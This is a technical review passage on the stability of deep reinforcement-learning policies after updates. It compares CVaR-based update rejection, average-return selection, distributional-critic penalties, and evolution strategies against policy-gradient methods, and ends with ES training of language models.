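Block and colleagues trained networks to imitate a SAC policy on Walker2d, using 1,000 episodes of its behavior. The imitators' returns swung widely between consecutive updates, while their error in predicting the expert's actions fell smoothly. The swings remained even when each return was averaged over 20 starting positions, though 20 may be too few to show whether the expected return itself was jagged. More data and different network sizes did not remove the swings, but larger batches and lower learning rates reduced them, which indicates that noise in the updates triggered them.

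### Smoothing by action noise

Random actions also smooth the landscape. Wang, Herbert and Gao show that Gaussian action noise blurs the return in the same way that heat spreads through a material. If the return from a given state rises and falls in waves of length ℓ as the action changes, noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the height of those waves by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\ell^2}$$

Noise with σ = 0.05 shrinks waves of length 0.1 to less than 1 percent of their height, but waves of length 1 keep 95 percent. It therefore removes fine roughness and preserves the broad slope that training needs. Too much noise also removes narrow peaks, such as the one at the quadrotor's best policy.

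They trained a Hopper to stand still at noise levels of 0.005, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and training was stable only at 0.05 and 0.5. At 0.05, the policy moved from a rough region to a smooth one, and the final landscape was smooth even when the policy ran without noise. Training with noise can therefore lead to a stable deterministic policy, but the Hopper solution that Ahmed and colleagues examined shows that it does not guarantee one.

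### Choosing which landscape to measure

The averaged landscape is the right one for comparing policies that will start from many positions. It is also the right one for judging whether an update makes a policy worse overall, because an LTP from a single starting position also counts updates that only change where the policy falls. For evaluating a policy before deployment, the average should include action noise only if the deployed policy will also act randomly. For studying the progress of training algorithms such as PPO, the average should include the noise because these algorithms estimate their gradients from noisy actions.

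Fixing the start and removing all randomness is better for studying how failures happen, because the evaluator can replay a fall exactly and compare it with a successful copy's run. It also matches uses where a system repeatedly faces the same situation. Block and colleagues found a similar effect in a small language model trained on children's stories. When the model always chose the most probable next word, versions a few updates apart continued the same opening with different stories. Someone who relies on one prompt could therefore see a large change in output after an update, even if the average quality over all prompts stayed the same.

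## Choosing updates by their effect on the distribution

A developer who can measure how often a policy fails after an update can use that measurement to find policies that fail less often. Rahn and colleagues did this for simulated robots, but their method required many test episodes. Jabs and colleagues later proposed a method that needs no extra episodes. It produced steadier policies on three of four robots, though their explanation for the improvement has gaps.

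### Straight lines between policies

To explore the landscape between two policies, Rahn and colleagues mixed their parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\,\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At α = 0.5, each weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two networks. There is no obvious reason why the averaged network should be able to walk.

The experiments began with selected pairs of TD3 policies that had similar mean returns but different spreads of return after an update. Each Brax robot had three pairs from the same run, 100,000 to 700,000 training steps apart, and three from different runs. The return fell into wide valleys between policies from different runs but not between policies from the same run, where the landscape gradually changed from rough around one policy to smooth around the other.

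A larger experiment used 1,000 random pairs of policies for each robot, half from the same run and half from different runs. For each pair, Rahn and colleagues created 100 intermediate policies and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0003 to estimate the average return nearby. They counted a collapse whenever this average fell below 10 percent of the weaker endpoint's return. Collapses were far less common within runs, where the return hardly dropped on average. A smaller experiment with PPO on four Atari games, using at least 20 pairs of each kind per game, also found far fewer collapses within runs.

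The 10 percent rule detects only severe drops. Between two policies that return 3,000, an intermediate policy that returns 400 does not count as a collapse. The rule also misses long tails because it is based on average return. An intermediate policy like B in the earlier example returns 150 on 5 percent of copies and 3,150 on the rest, but still averages 3,000.

So the evidence that a safe path can connect a fragile policy to a steady one comes mainly from the selected pairs. For the 12 same-run pairs, Rahn and colleagues also tested 1,000 noisy copies of each intermediate policy. The mean return stayed roughly constant or changed smoothly along each path, even when the standard deviations at the two ends differed.

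They suggest that each run specializes in its own family of behaviors, which would explain the valleys between runs. But the order of the hidden units could also cause these valleys. Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change what it computes, and two runs are unlikely to put similar units in the same positions. Suppose a ReLU network has two hidden units with incoming weights of 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1 and −1. Its output always equals its input. Swapping the units changes both pairs of weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the output the same. Halfway between the two sets of weights, however, every weight is zero, so the output is always zero.

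According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), loss usually rises substantially along a straight path between two networks unless they share the early part of their training or the units of one are first reordered to match the other. Policies from the same run meet the first condition. For policies from different runs, an evaluator could match the units and interpolate again. If the valleys disappeared, they would not be evidence of incompatible behaviors.

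Fine-tuned language models can show the same connection. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares models trained by evolution strategies with models trained by GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. At three points along the line between the models, accuracy stayed close to or above the level expected from the endpoints. This fits the shared-training explanation, since both methods presumably started from the same pretrained model.

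The paths to a known steady policy show that a policy can become steadier without passing through a region of low return. Such a path has little practical use by itself, because a developer who already has the steady policy can use it directly. Rahn and colleagues next looked for such paths without knowing where they would end.

### Rejecting updates by CVaR

Their method continues TD3 training from an existing policy θ but tests each proposed update before keeping it. The developer chooses a CVaR level α, a number of test copies N and a tolerance δ. The method then repeats these steps:

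1. Draw N random batches from the stored experience. Apply each one separately to θ and record the returns of the N updated copies.
2. Draw one more batch B and compute the proposed policy θ' = u(θ, B).
3. Test θ' in the same way, by applying N separate updates to it and recording the returns.
4. Compute the α-CVaR, the average return among the worst share α of copies, for both sets of returns.
5. Keep θ' if

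$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta') \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)$$

Otherwise, restore the networks and the stored experience to their earlier state.

Step 3 tests the policies that could follow θ', not θ' itself, so the method can reject a policy that runs well if too many of its possible successors fall.

Policy B has a 10% CVaR of 1,650, so with a tolerance of 5 percent the proposed policy needs a CVaR of at least 1,567.5. If the proposal keeps the same two possible returns but raises the failure rate from 5 to 6 percent, its CVaR is 1,350 and the method rejects it. A failure rate of 5.2 percent gives a CVaR of 1,590, which is acceptable.

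The tolerance applies to each step separately, so small losses can accumulate. After 40 accepted updates that each lower CVaR by 5 percent, only 13 percent of the original CVaR remains. The formula also does not work as intended when CVaR is negative, because it then requires the proposal to be better than the current policy. If θ has a CVaR of −100, a tolerance of 5 percent requires the proposal's CVaR to be at least −95.

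Rahn and colleagues found that α = 10 percent gave the best balance between robustness and performance. They do not state the values of N or δ.

They tested the method on at least ten starting policies per robot, with five repetitions each. Over 40 gradient steps, it reduced the left-tail probability (LTP) more than ordinary TD3 did, as measured by the mean, the median and the interquartile mean. This comparison matters because a policy chosen for its noisy neighborhood may well become steadier after 40 updates of any kind.

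The size of the reduction is harder to interpret because the charts show the improvement in the logarithm of the LTP, and the paper does not give the base. None of the plotted improvements is much larger than 1. An improvement of 1 would reduce an LTP of 10 percent to 3.7 percent with natural logarithms, or to 1 percent with base-10 logarithms. An LTP of zero has no finite logarithm, so the averages also depend on how the analysis treats policies that stop failing altogether.

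The method and the LTP both use returns from a single reference starting state, so the improvement may not extend to other starting states. Measuring the LTP from some of those states would show whether it does.

### The cost and noise of each decision

Steps 1 and 3 require N episodes each, so testing 40 proposals takes 80N episodes. With N = 1,000, the number of copies used in the landscape maps, this is 80,000 episodes or up to 80 million simulated steps, compared with one million steps for a complete TD3 training run. With N = 100, the test takes up to eight million steps.

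Testing every update in a full training run would take far more episodes. TD3 makes about 500,000 policy updates in a million steps, so even N = 100 would require 100 million episodes. The method is better suited to repairing a finished policy. This fits with what Rahn and colleagues suggest, which is that developers tune a policy further between training and deployment. The repair has to happen in simulation because many of the test copies would make a real robot fall.

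Reducing N saves episodes but makes the decisions less reliable. If an update leaves policy B's distribution unchanged and the tolerance is 5 percent, sampling noise alone would make the method reject this harmless update about 39 percent of the time with N = 1,000 and about 44 percent of the time with N = 100. A high rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that most proposed updates are dangerous. With N = 1,000, the method would also accept about 23 percent of the updates that raise the failure rate to 6 percent.

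A developer could reduce the episodes needed for forty proposals from 80N to 41N by reusing results. After a rejection, the sample for θ is still valid, and after an acceptance, the sample for θ' can serve as the next baseline. However, accepted policies would tend to be those with lucky estimates, so every later proposal would have to match an inflated baseline.

### Selection by average return

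Older methods also test updates before accepting them, but they compare average returns. TD3 normally keeps a second copy of its policy that slowly follows the one in training. In *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates*, Tessler, Merlis and Mannor (2019) froze this copy between tests. Every 10,000 or 50,000 training steps, depending on the task, they ran ten episodes with each policy and replaced the frozen copy only if the policy in training was better according to a one-sided t-test at a confidence level of 80 to 90 percent. On HalfCheetah, this added 20,000 test steps for every 50,000 training steps.

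The modified algorithm started more slowly than TD3 but overtook it, and its performance dropped less between evaluations. Tessler and colleagues re-evaluated the frozen policy at every test to avoid the inflated baseline that comes from reusing an old score. A simpler version that compared averages and reused the old score did about as well overall on the measure of sudden drops, although it was less stable on a pole-balancing task. The bias from reuse may therefore be tolerable in some cases.

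Ten episodes are too few to detect rare failures. A policy that falls in 5 percent of episodes has a 60 percent chance of completing all ten without a fall. The t-test also assumes normally distributed returns, which is a poor approximation when a robot either walks or falls.

*Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling* (Ahmed, Bergou and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test during training with PPO, TRPO and DDPG (a predecessor of TD3). One version keeps the new policy only if its average return is at least as high as the old one's. Another tests a blend of the old and new parameters instead of the new policy, and a third chooses the best of the old, new and blended policies. The interpolation results give some reason to expect a blend of two policies from the same run to work.

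They also calculate how many episodes E would guarantee reliable decisions. If returns lie between 0 and M, and training makes T decisions, it is enough to run

$$E \ge \frac{M^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2T}{p}$$

episodes per policy. Then, with probability at least 1 − p, no accepted update lowers the expected return by more than 2ε. For returns up to 3,150, ten decisions, ε = 100 and p = 5 percent, this is about 3,000 episodes per policy. Ahmed, Bergou and colleagues used five in their main experiments, on the grounds that returns vary much less in practice than the formula allows. In a separate test on Hopper, 10 or 20 episodes gave noisy decisions, 50 to 100 worked best, and 200 slowed learning.

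The results are mixed. On HalfCheetah, blending raised DDPG's average return from 576 to 1,138 and reduced the standard deviation across runs from 750 to 186. On Hopper, it lowered PPO's average return from 826 to 339. On Walker2D, the paper's measure of variability worsened for every combination of algorithm and version. Training lasted only 100,000 steps, so many of these policies were still weak, and the results may not carry over to trained walkers.

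*Learning When to Refine* (2026) still uses this approach to train a policy that decides when a solver for physical equations should refine its solution. After each training cycle, the developers run the old and new policies on the same held-out problems and keep the new one only if its mean error is lower. Using the same problems for both removes some of the chance variation from the comparison.

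Tests of average return suit a developer who will freeze the chosen policy, but they do not measure the risk of continuing to train it.

### Penalizing the shape of predicted returns

Jabs and colleagues wanted steadier policies without having to run updated copies of them. Their method changes the critic, which PPO uses to estimate an action's advantage Â, or how much better the action is than the policy's average. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

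An ordinary critic predicts one number, the expected return. They replaced it with a distributional critic, which predicts 51 quantiles of the return from each state, and computed the skewness and kurtosis of that predicted distribution Z. They then subtracted one of these from the advantage:

$$\hat A_t \leftarrow \hat A_t - w\,\mathrm{Skew}\big(Z(s_t)\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat A_t \leftarrow \hat A_t - w\,\mathrm{Kurt}\big(Z(s_t)\big)$$

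The weight w sets the strength of the penalty, which is meant to steer the policy away from states where returns are skewed or have extreme outliers.

Z describes randomness within an episode, not the effect of changing the parameters, but the two could be related. If small random changes to a robot's actions in some state often make it fall, the slightly different actions of an updated policy may make it fall there too.

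The table adds four modified versions of PPO to the earlier figures for plain PPO. Jabs and colleagues trained every version for 60 million steps. Each figure is the standard deviation of returns after one update, averaged over ten runs.

| Robot | PPO | PPO with CVaR rejection | Distributional critic, no penalty | Kurtosis penalty | Skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 | 98 |
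| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 | 288 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 |

The kurtosis penalty reduced the spread by 75 percent on both Walker2D and Hopper and by 27 percent on Ant. CVaR rejection reduced it by only 12 to 20 percent on those robots. On HalfCheetah, both methods increased the spread, rejection by 40 percent and the kurtosis penalty by 56 percent, so plain PPO had the smallest spread there. Final returns were broadly similar across the methods.

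The distributional critic alone does not explain the improvement. Without a penalty, it raised the spread on Walker2D from 799 to 1,246 and made almost no difference on Hopper. The reductions are large enough to take seriously, but they have no error bars, and an average over ten runs can change a lot if one or two runs end in very noisy neighborhoods.

### Problems with the explanation

Jabs and colleagues argue that PPO becomes unstable when its critic fails to track changes in the return. They sampled 10,000 batches per robot and applied each one as a separate update. The correlation between the resulting returns and the critic's values was 0.74 on HalfCheetah, 0.50 on Hopper, 0.49 on Ant and 0.20 on Walker2D. Plain PPO had the smallest spread of the five methods only on HalfCheetah, where the correlation was highest, which they take as support for their hypothesis.

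However, the hypothesis predicts that the variance of the critic's values rises and falls with the variance of the returns. A single policy has only one variance of each kind, so testing this requires many policies. The reported figures appear to be correlations between the values and returns themselves at the final checkpoint. Values and returns could be unrelated from one batch to the next even if both became less variable during training. Measuring both variances at many checkpoints would test the hypothesis directly.

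HalfCheetah is also the only robot with a high correlation, so anything else unusual about it could explain the result, such as its episodes not ending early when the robot gets stuck. Among the other three robots, the ranking doesn't closely follow the correlations. Ant and Hopper have almost the same correlation, but the kurtosis penalty helped much more on Hopper.

The skewness penalty has the wrong sign for its purpose. Skewness is negative when the long tail is on the left, so subtracting it raises the advantage. With w = 0.1, the advantage rises by 0.41 for a state whose predicted returns resemble policy B's, with a skewness of −4.1, and falls by 0.41 for a state with rare, unusually good returns like policy D's. To discourage asymmetry in either direction, if that is the aim, the formula needs the absolute value of the skewness. The kurtosis penalty doesn't have this problem, but it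 is about the same for B and D because both have a kurtosis of about 18. Jabs and colleagues accept this, arguing that extremely good outliers are also hard to learn from.

A more basic problem applies to both penalties. As printed, they depend only on the state and not on the action. Suppose two actions are equally likely in some state and have advantages of 1 and −1. A kurtosis of 18 with w = 0.1 lowers them to −0.8 and −2.8, but the first action is still better by 2. In a basic policy-gradient algorithm, subtracting any function b(s) of the state leaves the expected update unchanged, because

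$$\int \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)\,da \;=\; b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \int \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,da \;=\; b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0$$

The penalty also doesn't change the advantages of the earlier actions that led to the state, so it doesn't directly train the policy to avoid that state. Including the penalty in the reward would do so.

Unlike a basic policy-gradient algorithm, PPO typically reuses each batch for several steps and clips large changes in action probabilities, so the penalty does not cancel exactly. The penalty also changes how much the updates vary from batch to batch. These side effects might have made the policies steadier, which could explain why the skewness penalty worked nearly as well as the kurtosis penalty on Walker2D despite its sign. A control experiment could replace the kurtosis with an arbitrary function of the state that has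 a similar size and spread. If the policies became just as steady, the shape of the predicted distribution would not be the reason. The argument would not apply if the code computes the penalty separately for each action, as the notation Z(s, a) elsewhere in the paper might suggest.

Jabs and colleagues report neither LTP nor CVaR, but by Cantelli's inequality, a large reduction in standard deviation still lowers the maximum possible failure rate. For a policy with a mean return of 2,000, up to 39 percent of updated copies could return half the mean or less if the standard deviation is 799, but at most 3.7 percent could if it is 196. These are upper limits, so the actual failure rate may have fallen much less, or may have been low from the start.

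The HalfCheetah results are ambiguous because unusually good copies also raise the standard deviation. CVaR rejection does not aim to reduce the standard deviation. It can accept an update that raises most copies' returns and leaves the worst unchanged, which increases the spread without making failures more common. Comparing the methods by the 10% CVaR of their final policies would show whether rejection failed on HalfCheetah or only did poorly on standard deviation.

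## Evolution strategies compared with policy gradients

Testing each update for robustness adds many episodes to training, but evolution strategies (ES) already run perturbed copies of the policy and learn by maximizing their average return. As one would expect from this objective, ES policies withstood parameter noise better than policies from algorithms such as PPO on a simulated humanoid and several small control tasks. The advantage did not appear in Atari games, and it shrank on larger networks.

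### The objective

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for simulated robots and Atari games by maximizing

$$J_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim N(0,I)}\big[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]$$

This is the mean of the return distribution under Gaussian perturbation of size σ. Its gradient is

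$$\nabla J_\sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big]$$

J averages R over a bell curve centered on θ. When θ moves, the curve moves and R stays where it is, so the derivative applies only to the formula for the curve. ES can therefore climb J even where the return itself jumps. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw n noise vectors ε₁, …, εₙ.
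2. Run the copy θ + σεᵢ for each of them and record its return Rᵢ.
3. Add (α/nσ) Σ Rᵢεᵢ to θ, where α is the learning rate.

Salimans and colleagues draw the noise in opposite pairs. Suppose the copy at θ + σε has a return of 3,100 and the copy at θ − σε has a return of 2,900. The pair then contributes 200ε, which moves θ toward the better copy. If both returns were 1,000 lower, the contribution would be the same. In practice, the algorithm replaces returns with ranks so that one extreme return cannot dominate the step.

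Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO and TRPO add noise to the actions rather than to the parameters θ, which stay fixed during data collection. Salimans and colleagues point out that action noise also smooths the return, but it does not directly reward a policy for continuing to perform well when its parameters change slightly.

ES rewards high returns among a policy's neighbors in parameter space, but only on average. If policies A and B from the earlier example had their tabulated return distributions at the training noise σ, the ES objective would score them equally, because both have a mean return of 3,000. The objective includes neither left-tail probability nor CVaR.

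How strongly evolution strategies favor robust policies also depends on σ. When σ is small, the average return over perturbations acts like the original return plus a penalty on curvature. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (2025) illustrates with a small example that this penalty disappears as the perturbations shrink to zero.

### When smoothing changes the best policy

Suppose the return depends on a single parameter. It is 3,000 within 0.01 of one value (the narrow peak), 2,000 within 0.05 of a distant value (the broad peak), and zero everywhere else. With σ = 0.02, 38 percent of perturbed copies stay on the narrow peak, for an average return of about 1,150, while 99 percent stay on the broad peak, for an average of about 1,975. The broad peak therefore has the higher average, which is what ES maximizes. With σ = 0.004, the narrow peak has the higher average, about 2,963 compared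 with 2,000.

*Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (2018) notes that the maximum of J cannot exceed the maximum return. In general, the two optima are not guaranteed to be close.

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran ES on two-parameter landscapes in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. In one, the return rises along a narrowing path. ES with σ = 0.12 stopped partway because too many of its perturbed copies fell off the path, while an algorithm that follows the local slope reached the end. In another, the return rises toward a central point but drops to zero in the area immediately around it. With σ = 0.16, ES settled in the middle of this area, where most of its copies did well but the policy itself had the lowest return in the landscape.

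Smoothing can also help. On a landscape with a series of small local peaks, ES with σ = 0.16 passed over them to the highest region, while the slope-following algorithm stopped at the first peak.

### Humanoid walkers under random noise

Lehman and colleagues then tested whether ES finds more robust policies on a real benchmark, a simulated humanoid that has to walk. Later studies took their measurement from this experiment. They compared three training methods:

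- ES, with noise of σ = 0.02.
- A genetic algorithm (GA), which keeps the best 5 percent of about 12,500 networks and creates new ones by adding noise to the survivors. Its noise had σ = 0.00224, because larger mutations destabilized training.
- TRPO, which follows a policy gradient and never perturbs the parameters at random.

All three methods trained the same network, with two hidden layers of 256 tanh units and about 167,000 weights. Lehman and colleagues picked ten policies from each method with an average return of about 6,000, to keep differences in skill out of the comparison.

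The researchers ran each unperturbed policy for 1,000 episodes. They then made 1,000 noisy copies of it and ran each copy for 100 episodes, which averages out most of the randomness in the environment. A policy's robustness score is the median return of its copies divided by the unperturbed policy's return. At σ = 0.02, ES policies scored significantly higher than TRPO and GA policies.

The GA result helps explain why, as it suggests that random mutation during training is not enough to produce robust policies. The GA also perturbs parameters at random, but it selects each network by that network's return, not by the returns of its copies. Its policies scored below TRPO's even when Lehman and colleagues tested them with the GA's noise, which was nine times smaller than the noise for TRPO.

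The comparison favors ES in one respect, because the test used the same noise that ES had trained with. Over 167,000 weights, that noise has a length of about 8.2, or 67 times that of a full Adam step at a learning rate of 0.0003, so the experiment doesn't show how the policies would cope with a single further update.

Weight size could also have contributed. ES took 100 Adam steps with a step size of 0.01, so a weight could move by about 1, or 50 times the test noise. If ES policies ended up with larger weights than TRPO policies, the same noise would be smaller relative to those weights.

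The score uses the median, so it also doesn't reflect rare failures. If policy B returns 3,150 unperturbed, it scores 1, the same as A, and would still score 1 if 49 percent of its copies collapsed.

### A contrary result on Atari games

Some of the same researchers expected to find this advantage in Atari games too, but did not. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) compared seven training algorithms on 13 games, with three runs each. The researchers added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the convolutional layers, which process the image. The results showed no clear overall trend, but the two policy-gradient methods, A2C and IMPALA, lost less of their performance than the others, including ES and a GA.

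Such and colleagues perturbed only the convolutional layers because the later layers differ between algorithms. Those later layers contain more than 90 percent of the weights in this type of network, and ES perturbs all of them during training, so the test is a poor match for the noise that ES policies should tolerate. It is still evidence against a general rule that ES policies are more robust to any parameter noise.

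### Neighborhood width

Nisioti and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2026. Their agents learn twenty tasks in a row, without any signal when the task changes. In some settings two tasks alternate, and in others there is a longer sequence. They compared ES and a GA with PPO and four variants of it:

- ReDo-PPO periodically resets hidden units that have stopped responding.
- TRAC-PPO pulls the weights back toward their starting values.
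- C-CHAIN limits how much an update changes the policy's behavior on other data.
- PBT-PPO trains up to eight PPO policies in turn, and the worst ones copy the best.

To compare different tasks, they rescale returns so that an untrained network scores 0 and the best method's average scores 1. A policy solves a task if it scores at least 0.5. For methods with a population, they test the average of the members' parameters. They then measure neighborhood width as follows:

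1. Perturb every weight matrix and bias vector with Gaussian noise, scaled to a fraction ε of its norm.
2. Make 64 such copies at each of eight values of ε, from 0.001 to 3.
3. Record the share of copies that no longer solve the task.
4. Find the ε at which this share reaches one half, interpolating on a logarithmic scale.

For example, if 20 percent of copies fail at ε = 0.1 and 80 percent fail at ε = 0.3, the width is √(0.1 × 0.3), or about 0.17. When half of 64 copies fail, the estimated failure rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. This is precise enough for estimating the width but far too coarse to detect failures in 1 percent of copies.

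The table shows each method's width relative to PPO's, as the median over 13 settings. The settings cover three classic control problems (CartPole, Acrobot and MountainCar) and MiniGrid, in which an agent finds its way across a room.

| Where the neighborhood ends | ES | GA | PBT-PPO | TRAC-PPO | C-CHAIN | ReDo-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of copies fail (standard definition) | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
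| A quarter of copies fail | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 90 percent of copies fail | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Median return drops below 90 percent of the policy's own | 5.7 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Median return drops below 50 percent of the policy's own | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

ES has the widest neighborhood under every definition, 2.2 to 5.7 times as wide as PPO's depending on the definition. The ratio also varies between tasks. Under the standard definition, ES neighborhoods were on average 34 times as wide as PPO's on CartPole but only 2.7 times as wide on MountainCar.

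The GA's neighborhoods were wider than PPO's on three of the four tasks, but on MountainCar they were only about a third as wide. For MountainCar, Nisioti and colleagues used a version of the GA that adjusts its own mutation size, which stayed at its minimum of 0.00001 throughout the second half of every run. Selection never tested the policy against noise near the edge of its neighborhood. Together with the humanoid result, this suggests that an evolutionary method needs sizable noise during training to produce wide neighborhoods.

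### Unsolved checkpoints and larger networks

Nisioti and colleagues measured width only at checkpoints that solved their own task, because the measure would count a failed policy's plateau of low return as very wide. This rule excluded 27 percent of PPO's checkpoints from the last five tasks and 3 percent of the GA's. The PPO figures therefore describe its more successful policies. If the excluded policies were also the most fragile, PPO's typical neighborhood is narrower than the table suggests. An evaluator should report the share of excluded checkpoints next to the width, because someone who needs a policy that works after a perturbation would count them as failures even without noise.

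Even among solved checkpoints, width partly reflects skill. A policy with a rescaled return of 0.55 stops solving the task after losing 9 percent of that return, while a policy with a return of 1 can lose half. PPO often learned later tasks less well, so its policies may have had a smaller margin. The last two rows of the table avoid this problem by comparing the copies' returns with the policy's own, and ES still leads by a factor of 3.4 to 5.7.

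Network size is a more serious limit. The policies for the 13 settings had between 371 and 7,758 parameters. On HalfCheetah (19,590 parameters) and the physics puzzles of Kinetix (1.1 million), Nisioti and colleagues added equal noise to every weight and measured how much the policy's actions changed. The resulting ES width was 1.3 to 1.8 times PPO's with noise of 0.03, but only 1.05 to 1.35 times with noise of 0.1 on HalfCheetah.

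The Kinetix experiments also measured how parameter noise affected return. With noise of 0.02, the amount used in ES training, 6 percent of ES copies, 7 percent of PPO copies and 28 percent of GA copies scored noticeably worse on a level that had been solved without the noise. With noise of 0.04, the shares were 23 percent for ES and 20 percent for PPO.

These larger networks also used tanh units and were applied to harder tasks, so size alone may not explain the smaller lead. ES still had a clear advantage with the humanoid network, which was larger than the HalfCheetah one and also used tanh.

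### Random directions and update directions

Random noise might be an unfair test of PPO, which moves along estimated gradients and not in random directions. PPO policies could tolerate their own updates well even if they tolerate random noise badly. To check this, Nisioti and colleagues took the parameters θ_t at the end of one task and θ_{t+1} at the end of the next, and tested policies along the line

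$$\theta_t + f\,(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)$$

for values of f from 0.1 to 8. They compared this with 64 random directions, scaled so that each weight matrix and bias vector moved just as far. For each kind of move they found the f at which half of the policies no longer solved the first task.

The median ratio of the two values over the 13 settings was 1.00 for PPO, so its neighborhood is as narrow along its own path as in random directions. The ratio was similar for C-CHAIN (0.98) and TRAC-PPO (1.12). ReDo-PPO could move about twice as far along its own path as in random directions (1.97), so random noise understates its tolerance of changes along that path. When the two tasks differed only in their physics, every method could move much further along its path, because the same policies tended to solve both tasks.

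This check supports the comparison between ES and PPO, but it doesn't test single updates. On the classic control problems, the move from one task to the next combines 480,000 gradient steps. A line between points that far apart could miss a sharp drop after one step, like those Sullivan and colleagues found along gradients. The line also leads toward a solution of another task, so the loss of the first task is partly ordinary forgetting. A direct test would apply many single updates to each policy, as Rahn and colleagues did, and compare them with random noise of the same length.

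### Learning new tasks and keeping old ones

Nisioti and colleagues measured width because they expected it to help an agent that keeps learning. If many policies near the current one also solve the next task, the agent can learn that task without changing its parameters much or forgetting the old one. They scored this balance as the return on each task just after training on it, minus the return the agent later loses on it. ES had the best balance in 8 of 18 settings, significantly ahead of every gradient-based method. No gradient-based method had a comparable lead over ES and the GA in any setting.

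The shared neighborhood best matches this idea. It is the fraction of 64 copies at ε = 0.1 that solve both the current task and the next one. Its rank correlation with the balance score was 0.77, and it stayed between 0.73 and 0.77 at the other radii tested. The correlation remained significant when methods were compared only within the same setting, so some tasks being easier does not fully explain it.

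However, part of the correlation follows from the definitions. If a policy already solves both tasks, most slightly perturbed copies of it will too, and it is unlikely to forget either task. The shared neighborhood may therefore indicate that a policy works on both tasks, rather than that width itself prevents forgetting.

The PBT-PPO results are a reason for caution about treating neighborhood width as a cause. Among the gradient-based methods, PBT-PPO had the best balance in more settings than any other, and also the widest neighborhoods. But its neighborhoods narrowed during training while its lead in retained return grew. Nisioti and colleagues also trained a single PPO policy with one-eighth of the usual updates, the same number each of PBT-PPO's eight members receives, and it did about as well as PBT-PPO on Acrobot and MountainCar.

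### Lower returns on HalfCheetah

On HalfCheetah, the gradient-based methods reached higher returns than ES and the GA, even when the task never changed. Nisioti and colleagues attribute this to smoothing, because good HalfCheetah policies are finely tuned and ES averages away narrow peaks in the return that gradient steps can climb.

Another possible explanation is that ES made too few updates. Each ES update on HalfCheetah used 1,536 episodes, so ES made only 16 updates per task, while PPO made 768,000 gradient steps with the same number of simulated time steps. Training ES for longer with the same noise would help distinguish the two explanations. If its return leveled off below PPO's, smoothing would be the likely cause, and if it kept rising, the likely cause would be too few updates.

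Reducing the noise level σ is not an easy fix, because ES mostly failed to learn in tests on the smaller tasks when σ was a tenth or three-tenths of its usual value. At ten times the usual value, ES collapsed in all of these tests.

### Language models

ES maximizes J, the average return of noisy copies of the policy, but training doesn't necessarily make the policy less sensitive to noise. J equals the unperturbed policy's return minus the average loss from perturbation, so J can rise even if that loss grows. For example, if training raises the unperturbed policy's success rate from 50 to 90 percent while the average loss grows from 0 to 20 points, J rises from 50 to 70 percent.

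In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of change in Qwen 2.5 7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model. They trained it with ES on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. Each iteration used 30 copies with σ = 0.001. At several checkpoints they also tested 300 copies at each of nine noise levels on the 800 training problems.

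Before training, adding noise to the model's parameters spread out the copies' scores but hardly changed their average. By iteration 100, noise clearly lowered the average, and the drop was larger by iteration 500. On Sudoku at iteration 500, copies perturbed at the noise level used in training scored several standard deviations below the unperturbed model. The model kept improving even though, for most of training, every copy was worse than the model it came from.

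ES can learn from such copies because its step depends only on the differences between their scores, so a loss that all of them share has no effect, as in the pair above. When Dailey and colleagues tested the same directions at smaller noise levels, the copies' scores mostly correlated with their scores at larger noise levels.

A simple model explains how every copy can score below the original. Suppose the return has zero slope at the original parameters, curves downward equally in r directions, and is flat in all others. The average loss from noise is then √(r/2) times the standard deviation of the copies' returns, so with r = 200 the average copy scores ten standard deviations below the original. The loss can still be small in absolute terms if the copies all score nearly the same. These results therefore show that ES training can leave a model more sensitive to noise than it was at the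 start, but not that the trained model fails under noise.

ES also moves language models much further than gradient-based training does. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* trained a model with four billion parameters on four tasks in sequence. At every checkpoint, ES had moved it 87 to 107 times as far from its starting point as GRPO had, with broadly similar accuracy on the trained tasks. Most of this distance is a random walk, whose expected length after T iterations with n copies and d parameters is

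$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{dT}{n}}$$

With α = 0.00075, T = 100 and n = 30, this gives a distance of about 87 for four billion parameters, and the measured distance after the first task was 87.3.

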